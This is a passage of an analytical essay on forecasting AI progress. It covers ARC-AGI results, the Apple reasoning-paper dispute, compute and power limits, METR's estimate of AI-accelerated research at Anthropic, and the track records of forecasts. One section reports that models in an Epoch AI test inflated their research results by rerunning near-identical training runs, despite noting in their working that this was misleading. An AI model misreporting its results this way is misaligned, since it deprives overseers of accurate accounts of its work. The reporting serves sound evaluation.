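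Models went from far below the average person to well above in less than a year. Either they had become much better at handling new rules, or they had practised on so many similar puzzles that the rules were no longer new. The foundation found a clue in favour of practice. The test describes the grids as numbers and doesn't say which colours they stand for, but an earlier version of Deep Think used the correct colour names in its working, so it must have seen material about ARC in training. It could have improved by practising on similar puzzles without having seen the hidden ones. A fixed style of puzzle therefore becomes a weaker test of adaptation as it becomes famous.

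ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore changed the format to small video games with no instructions. The player has to press buttons to learn what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then win, as successive levels add new rules. Unlike a static puzzle, which shows all the evidence at once, the games require the player to decide what to find out.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. On each level, the foundation takes a good first-time human player as the baseline, divides that person's number of actions by the agent's, and squares the result:

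level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

If the person needed 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 80 scores about 6%. Extra actions therefore lower the score sharply, while thinking before acting does not lower it at all.

At launch, people could finish all the games, while leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 1%. These models were already near or above the human average on ARC-AGI-2, so their skill at its grid puzzles carried over very little to the games. The launch scores are a poor guide to what the best agents of December 2026 can do, because several generations of models have appeared since.

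The foundation also found that a specially built scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97% on a game the scaffold's designers knew, but left it at 0 on another. The designers had done some of the adapting for the first game themselves, so the main ranking gives models no game-specific help. A company can use whatever scaffold gets a job done, but a forecast that agents will cope alone with situations nobody foresaw should be based on scores achieved without one.

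### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, before most of these results, a paper from Apple seemed to show that reasoning models didn't really reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder gradually. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767.

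Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well under their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

The quickest reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came within days from Alex Lawsen, who had begun it partly as a joke and later acknowledged errors in it. Two of its points have held up. Some of the failures were on river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, because they had six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three. Also, writing out tens of thousands of moves tests whether a model can sustain a long output more than whether it understands the puzzle. When asked for a short program that prints the moves, models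 could write one for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) then repeated the experiments. The models easily solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the unsolvable ones were removed. They still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they were allowed to produce the solution in stages. Apple had therefore found a real weakness in how those models carried out long procedures, but not enough to justify its title, *The Illusion of Thinking*.

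By November 2025, researchers had found a way around this weakness. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues used a small, cheap model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly. Each call to the model chose only the next move, and the system repeated the call until one answer led the others by enough votes. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, (1 − e)ⁿ, still applies, but this voting makes e, the error rate per step, very small.

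Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method, so their result is evidence that models can follow a plan reliably, not that they can invent one. An agent with a programming tool doesn't need the voting, since a few lines of code solve the puzzle for any number of disks. The Riemann proof is a much better answer to the claim that models can't reason through hard problems. The Apple experiments still have some value, though, as evidence on whether models use human-like processes. A person who understands the method for eight disks also understands it for nine and will solve it with enough patience, but the models of 2025 failed even when they were given the method.

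### What the forecasts need

The forecasts of research automation don't require models to think as people do. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model both depend on whether the work gets done. The mathematics supports these forecasts for problems where a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence for the forecasts of research taste, because Alpöge chose the direction that led to the Riemann proof. But Claude did more than routine work, and a model that can suggest the right length for a chain of theta lifts has at least some research taste.

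The LEAP experts' forecast for AGI also concerns results, but across every office occupation. A score of zero for long-term memory is a bigger obstacle in office work than in a six-week attempt on one theorem, because much of an experienced employee's value comes from what they remember about clients, colleagues and past mistakes.

Patel's original argument and Chollet's depend on how well AI adapts. Results like those on ARC-AGI-2 weaken these arguments only to the extent that the puzzles were new to the models, so ARC-AGI-3 is the better test. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends less on adaptation, because they expect adoption to be slow even if AI adapts well.

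Only LeCun's argument, that agents need a model of the world which text can't supply, rests directly on the reasoning process. The history of chess gives a reason to doubt arguments of this form. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won without reproducing a grandmaster's judgement. It examined about 200 million positions a second, while a grandmaster uses judgement to pick a handful to look at. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved in the work on Navier–Stokes, called that result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

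A process unlike human reasoning can still outperform people when the machine can make many inexpensive attempts and recognise a good one. A chess game has a result, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof. With checks like these, a model can try thousands of problems, abandon most of them, and produce a 17-million-line argument that no person would have had the patience to write. Judgement tasks have no such check, so making many attempts is a much poorer substitute for knowing what to try.

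Competence is also harder to predict when an agent doesn't reason as people do. An employer can assume that a person who has proved a great theorem can also follow a simple procedure, but those abilities may not go together in models. Williams raises the possibility of AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. An employer who wants to leave an agent alone with a job therefore has to test it on that job, including on skills the employer would take for granted in a person.

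## What could speed up or slow down the growth

Anyone who extends the time-horizon trend assumes that the inputs behind it will keep growing at a similar pace. Companies have improved their agents by spending money on more computing power, more efficient methods, new training tasks and researchers. Some of these inputs are becoming harder to increase. The main reason to expect faster growth anyway is that AI now does part of the research.

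### Computing power and electricity

Computing power is the easiest input to measure. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Kwa's model, which predicts 99% automation of AI research in 2032, assumes growth of 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The current rate is slightly below that, and a further slowdown before 2029 would make the predicted date later.

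In the same model, software becomes five times as efficient each year, so it contributes more to progress than chips do. But better software doesn't make up for a chip shortage for long, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Researchers also compete for chips with paying customers and, increasingly, with agents doing research.

Electricity could become a limit too. Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 at about 946 megawatts. At 2.5-fold a year, computing power grows almost a hundredfold in five years. If the largest data centre's computing power grew at that rate and chips became no more efficient, it would need over 90 gigawatts, more than twice Britain's average electricity demand. If chips did twice as much work per watt every two years, it would still need about 16 gigawatts. Companies can split the work between many sites, which makes it easier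 to find grid connections but doesn't reduce the total power needed.

AI companies may run short of money before they run short of electricity. Whitfill and colleagues forecast a slowdown from about 2028, based on OpenAI's own spending projections. Companies could buy more chips if agents brought in more revenue, so this limit depends partly on how useful agents turn out to be.

### Building and checking long tasks

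Reinforcement learning also needs a supply of tasks. A company can produce short programming exercises cheaply, but a task that takes a person a month is expensive to design, and each attempt takes longer to run and check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days for each of two research projects. The study covered only two because experts needed days to grade a result properly.

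Training at that rate would be impractical. If each attempt takes six days and training adjusts the model only after a whole batch finishes, it could get through only about 60 batches a year, even if experts could grade every attempt immediately.

AI reviewers might remove the cost of grading. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable reviewer could allow rapid progress through reinforcement learning. In the study, another copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts. It raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, and it never recommended acceptance. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Companies may also need few month-long training tasks if what agents learn on shorter ones carries over.

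### What it costs to run an agent on a longer task

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found moderate evidence in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the best results on METR's tests were becoming more expensive as they improved, and that even the cost per hour of human work replaced was rising.

Long tasks cost more partly because agents fail at them more often. In an earlier essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the agent's 50% horizon. On long tasks, success would fall faster than on the METR-style curve used earlier, in which the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

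Suppose an agent has a horizon of eight hours, each attempt costs $10 per hour of task length, and the user keeps trying until one attempt works:

| Task length | Success rate, Ord's model | Average cost per success | Success rate, METR-style curve | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | $160 | 50% | $160 |
| 16 hours | 25% | $640 | 33% | $480 |
| 32 hours | 6% | $5,120 | 20% | $1,600 |

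Cost rises faster than task length under either assumption. Better models reduce the cost. If a new model had a 32-hour horizon and its attempts cost the same, a 32-hour task would cost $640. The example also assumes that the user can recognise a failure at no cost. On a judgement task, an expert would have to read all 16 attempts that Ord's model predicts for the longest task, and the expert's time could easily cost more than running the agent.

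Figures from 2026 suggest that price limits the use of agents for some work but not all of it. At the $23,000 a day that Udinmwen reports for some OpenAI researchers, one person's agents would cost nearly $6 million a year, which few employers outside the AI industry would pay. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had $3,000 each for model use and left more than half of it unspent. They failed for reasons that a bigger budget would not have fixed.

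### Why faster coding need not mean equally faster research

Forecasters disagree most about how much AI speeds up AI research. A large speed-up in one part of the work can have a small effect on the whole. If a project has five weeks of coding and five weeks of other work, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, making the coding ten times as fast cuts the total from ten weeks to five and a half. The whole project is then about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

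| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed if that share is 10 times as fast | Overall speed if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

OpenAI reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments than before, but it expects overall progress to rise less than these measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

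The calculation can also underestimate AI's effect because it assumes that people keep working the same way. When code takes little effort to write, a researcher who used to spend a week choosing among five experiments might run all five. That also removes some of the slow work, provided the company has enough chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the size of the speed-up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR could see, among other things, the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark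 scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz. It didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace applies to well-specified tasks. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The published calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

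The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make comparisons between companies misleading.

It is unclear whether progress has sped up or made a single jump. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was one large step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Scores for unreleased models are evidence against this, and adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A single step would be no reason to expect even faster progress next year, so the case for further acceleration depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

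METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it called that figure substantially uncertain. The AI Futures Project based its November forecast on a factor of about 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling in multiplicative terms (2^0.8). Lorica reports that METR was confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, didn't explain the acceleration. But METR thought that other causes besides AI had probably played a part in late 2025.

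Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence from the public version. The redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, according to Cotra, and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check that finding either, but METR's independence is a reason to give it some weight.

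### How much help a doubling would take

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra explains why in three steps, which are easier to follow with simplified arithmetic.

Suppose that chips and software normally contribute equally to progress, one unit each. If chips keep contributing one unit, doubling the total from two units to four requires software to contribute three, triple its old rate. Cotra estimates this increase in software's rate at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up.

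Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better methods, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic's researchers now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's staff informally report that they are about 12 times as productive.

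A tenfold uplift is hard to reconcile with the bottleneck table. Even if AI worked instantly, it would have to do 90% of the work. This may be possible if Anthropic's researchers have reorganized their work around agents, but it would leave them little time for choosing directions and judging results, which people at OpenAI still do. People have also exaggerated AI's help in past self-reports.

A smaller acceleration would be much easier to explain. At 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, software would need to contribute 1.6 units, which takes about 2.6 times the labour before allowing for used-up ideas. A company could reach 1.3 times by giving its researchers very good tools, but reaching 2 times would require AI to do most of the research.

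### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research as of October. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI helped researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu said that people would continue to oversee the process, and did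 not claim that it ran on its own.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Forecasters usually reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs little human help. AI can assist with every job on Faisal's list and still speed up the overall work only slightly if people remain the bottleneck. The interview also came several weeks after the report, and Google had released three more Gemini 4 models by then. Those releases are weak evidence of acceleration, though, because a company can release four versions of a model in five weeks without learning to improve models any faster.

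Google's report on itself and METR's assessment of Anthropic may both be correct. If so, the AI Futures Project's forecast for the first company to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher should be based mainly on Anthropic, while forecasts for the whole field should assume a smaller speed-up. However, Google DeepMind was judging itself, while METR was judging Anthropic from outside.

### Agents doing research on their own

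Two tests from 2026 examined what agents can do without a researcher guiding them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the published method, had no internet access, and could each use 3,000 hours of GPU time.

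Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its version made training much slower. Comparing results after similar training time and excluding improvements that broke the rules reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, although they had noted in their working that this would be misleading. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research, which would use up much of the time it saves.

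These models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human method in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method from memory, but still didn't match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several poor results.

Kirgis and colleagues found better engineering but similar weaknesses in judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.8 spend six days on the central question of each of two unpublished papers, one about how far developers can control a language model's persona and the other about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model was built for. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded Claude's papers as they would conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

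The agents did the engineering unaided, except for one fault in the scaffold that people had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Most of the study's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' initial ideas were sensible and resembled what the original authors had first tried.

The agents then dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When reviewers criticized the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to the paper instead of starting again. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, they didn't inflate their results, and they gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced nearly all of the same failures.

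The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the scores were low enough that this probably didn't decide the outcome. Two projects are a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. Agents' research work has also improved steadily in OpenAI's data on delegated tasks.

These failures don't contradict METR's estimate, because Anthropic's researchers choose the questions and can stop an agent that is wasting its time. But they affect how long the acceleration can continue. If agents can't replace people's judgement, their judgement remains the slow part of the work, and the gains level off as in the bottleneck table. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much progress depends on open-ended research and how much comes from steadily raising a known score. Agents are already good at raising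 scores, so if most progress comes from that, AI could greatly speed up development before it can write a good research paper.

### Deliberate slowdown

Companies or governments could also decide to slow AI development. Some forecasts leave this possibility out on purpose. Lifland and colleagues predict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Kwa's conclusion about superhuman researchers before 2036 includes a similar exception. People who extend METR's trend often make the same assumption without stating it. The questions on Metaculus and in the LEAP survey are about when something will happen, so the answers should already include the chance of a slowdown, whether or not every forecaster considered it.

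Forecasts are harder to compare when some assume no slowdown and others allow for one. If someone gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 if nobody slows development, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past 2030, their overall forecast is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. Two people who report 60% and 42% may agree completely about the technology. But a slowdown of a few years is too short to explain the gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2050. Only a high chance of a very long halt could do that.

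The companies' positions are ambiguous. OpenAI writes that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision should depend on human control and informed democratic choice. In the same post, it reports strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

It may also be hard to agree on when to slow down. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November the company told investors that it might meet this threshold very soon, while Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models from July had already crossed an early warning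 threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

How much a slowdown would change the forecasts depends on who takes part. If every company had to wait three months before using each new model for research, four generations of models would take a year longer. If only the leading company waited, the first Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive later by at most that company's lead over its nearest rival. Lifland and colleagues therefore call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

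## How accurate past forecasts have been and how confident new ones can be

Many predictions about AI can already be checked, though not those for 2036. Forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests and how much money it would earn. Some of the boldest forecasters expected other changes too soon, and the people who follow AI most closely have repeatedly changed their predicted dates by years.

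### What tournaments and surveys got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by the time of the review. On four questions about AI, experts had given the actual result an average chance of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given that an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

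The same people expected too much of green technology, so they weren't simply too cautious about all new technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that just continued each existing trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the formula either. This supports extending METR's trend line by a year or two, but only weakly, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

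A larger group, of 421 people, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
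| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at December's rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

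The benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate, but revenue was almost double what even this enthusiastic group expected. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error. Even with the correct figure of $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19 billion.

Neither the tournament nor the 2025 survey helps much in deciding whose forecasts for the 2030s to believe. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to their views on long-term risks. In the survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate forecasters than those who expected it later.

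AI researchers have changed their long-range forecasts quickly. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. The 2047 date could still be right, but a median that can move 13 years in one year has a very large margin of error.

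### How *AI 2027* has done so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the dated numbers in *AI 2027*, which they co-wrote, by estimating how fast each quantity was moving relative to the scenario. They found that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. The forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their originally published curve,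 which contained an error.

By August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, up from about 65% in February. The increase doesn't mean that progress sped up by that much, because they had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The result also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February.

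The early 2026 chapter, about the automation of coding, held up well, but the mid-2026 chapter did not. In the story, China merges its AI projects and prioritizes computing power, and OpenBrain becomes secure against well-resourced criminal groups. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of China doing either, and doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level of security.

Small differences in pace can shift a milestone by months. One that comes 21 months into the scenario would take 28 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and 35 months at 60%. This roughly matches the forecasters' calculation for the Automated Coder (AC), which would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%.

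The grading is a useful check on the first year and a half of the *AI 2027* scenario, though the authors graded their own predictions. It is much weaker evidence about the later years. The scenario's most important prediction is that automated research will lead to superintelligence within about a year, and nothing graded so far tests that. A forecast can be right about slow early progress and still be completely wrong about when progress speeds up.

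### How the authors' own dates have moved

The *AI 2027* team never claimed to be confident about 2027. That year was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but his median had slipped to 2028 by publication. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team mostly kept the original timing because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

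AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives both authors' median forecasts, made up to January 2026, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They now define AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), though some early forecasts used looser definitions. The April 2026 forecasts follow from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

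| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported the January dates as a retreat from 2027. They exaggerated the change by comparing the year the authors once thought most likely with a new median or model output. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years.

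The dates for automated coding also moved later and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous models. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August their medians were November 2027 and January 2030. In November both expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Lifland's expectations had therefore moved at least two years earlier in three months.

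The group pushed its forecast back in December 2025 in large part because it lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, the group concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that this speed-up was already large. In August, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of that below 4%.

An event with a 4% chance happens about once in 25 times, so one surprise doesn't refute a model. But suppose a forecaster was equally confident in this model and in a rival that gave the same event a 20% chance. If the speed-up is real, the forecaster should now favour the rival by five to one.

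Revising a forecast in both directions is a good sign, since a forecaster who always revises the same way should have anticipated the next revision. But the size of these revisions is a reason for caution. Although the forecasters study the question full time, within a year they moved their medians by about as much as the time between the present and the dates they were forecasting.

### Two forecasts that events overtook

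On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI agent would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. The longest METR had measured when Cotra made the forecast was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, so the forecast already allowed for some acceleration. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

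By November the best horizon was about 40 hours, the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. A good forecaster should see results at or above their 80th percentile about one time in five, so the January forecast was better than it seemed in March. The March guess now looks too high, because at the current pace the horizon would take nearly five months to grow from 40 hours to 100. METR's 12-hour estimate was a weak reason to quadruple a forecast because its interval was extremely wide. Cotra had other reasons, including an AI-written web browser and C compiler, each of which would have taken a person weeks or months.

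Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts first moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025, after GPT-5's release, Greenblatt cut the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years. At that pace, it would reach 15 hours by November 2026 starting from METR's original estimate for GPT-5, or 23 hours starting from METR's later, higher estimate, both well short of 40 hours.

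By April 2026 Greenblatt had nearly doubled the probability, to a little under 30% by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains the main mistake in the earlier forecast. Greenblatt had expected agents' horizons on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. The new estimate was around 20 times. Agents can write their own tests for such work and keep correcting their mistakes. Greenblatt still found their judgement poor in many fields, and warned that the new probabilities were unstable because further thought alone had shifted them noticeably within a week.

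*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a similar reversal. Wiblin, a podcaster, set out to explain why experts' predicted dates for AGI were getting later, but by the time the research was finished, those dates were getting earlier again.

### Why ten years is too far for the trend line

Forecasters who disagree about the doubling time still predict fairly similar horizons one year out, but very different ones ten years out. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in late 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

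| Doubling time | Late 2027 | Late 2029 | Late 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 80 hours | 320 hours | 20 work-years |
| 7 months | 130 hours | 1,400 hours | 2,900 work-years |
| 3.6 months | 400 hours | 20 work-years | 220 million work-years |

A 12-month doubling time gives ten doublings by late 2036, which multiplies the horizon by 1,024, to about 41,000 hours. A 7-month doubling time gives 17 doublings, and a 3.6-month one gives 33. The horizon in the fastest forecast is 5 times that in the slowest after one year, 128 times after three, and over 10 million times after ten.

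A single task of 220 million work-years is meaningless, because that is more work than everyone employed in the United States does in a year. Even the slowest forecast reaches tasks too long to measure. If someone began a 20-year task today so that METR could time it, they would finish in 2046.

The measure may lose its meaning well before that. Cotra points out that one person has to keep all of a one-hour debugging task in mind, whereas a team can divide a month-long project and will nearly always divide one that takes years. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the others and so make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it works even partly, agents could go from week-long to year-long tasks much faster than the trend suggests, and the horizon would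 then be a poor measure of how much they had improved.

Extrapolating revenue growth produces the same kind of absurd result. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's growth in early 2026 continued, the company's revenue would equal world economic output in early 2028. The growth was real, but it can't continue for that long.

The trend line is more useful for estimating when agents will reach a given task length. A horizon of one working year is 5.6 doublings away. Agents would reach it in 2028 with a 3.6-month doubling time, in 2030 with a 7-month one and in 2032 with a 12-month one. They would fail to reach it by late 2036 only if the doubling time averaged more than 21 months, far longer than any METR has measured since 2019. It is harder to predict what agents that can finish year-long software tasks would be able to do in an ordinary office in the mid-2030s.

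### Where the uncertainty comes from

More and better tests would reduce only some of this uncertainty. The errors in human task times that ErnestScribbler examined could make time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error that size equals 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by about four months at the current pace.

The choice of curve matters much more, since changing a single parameter of the AI Futures Model can move its forecast date for AC by two decades. More data can help, but only slowly, because curves that fit the past equally well may not diverge for several more years.

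Nobody knows what horizon a milestone requires, either, and measuring today's agents can't settle it. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon needed for AC, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. With doublings every four months, that change alone moves the AC forecast about six months earlier. Kokotajlo had earlier considered horizons from one month to a hundred years. That range spans about ten doublings, which take three years at the current pace and six at the old one.

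The models also leave out events such as a war, a new law or a new training method. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely course of events will never include it, but its chance of happening at least once is 31% over one year, 67% over three and 97% over ten.

Forecasters usually deal with these last two problems by widening their ranges. In April 2025, Lifland's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026, Lifland still thought 2030 had been the better forecast, though that was before the November revision. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August forecast, lowered the model's chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. These adjustments are guesses,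 but leaving them out would mean assuming the model was right.

Measurement error is the smallest of these problems for now, but it is growing. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of METR's November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

### Whether ability can be measured in equal steps

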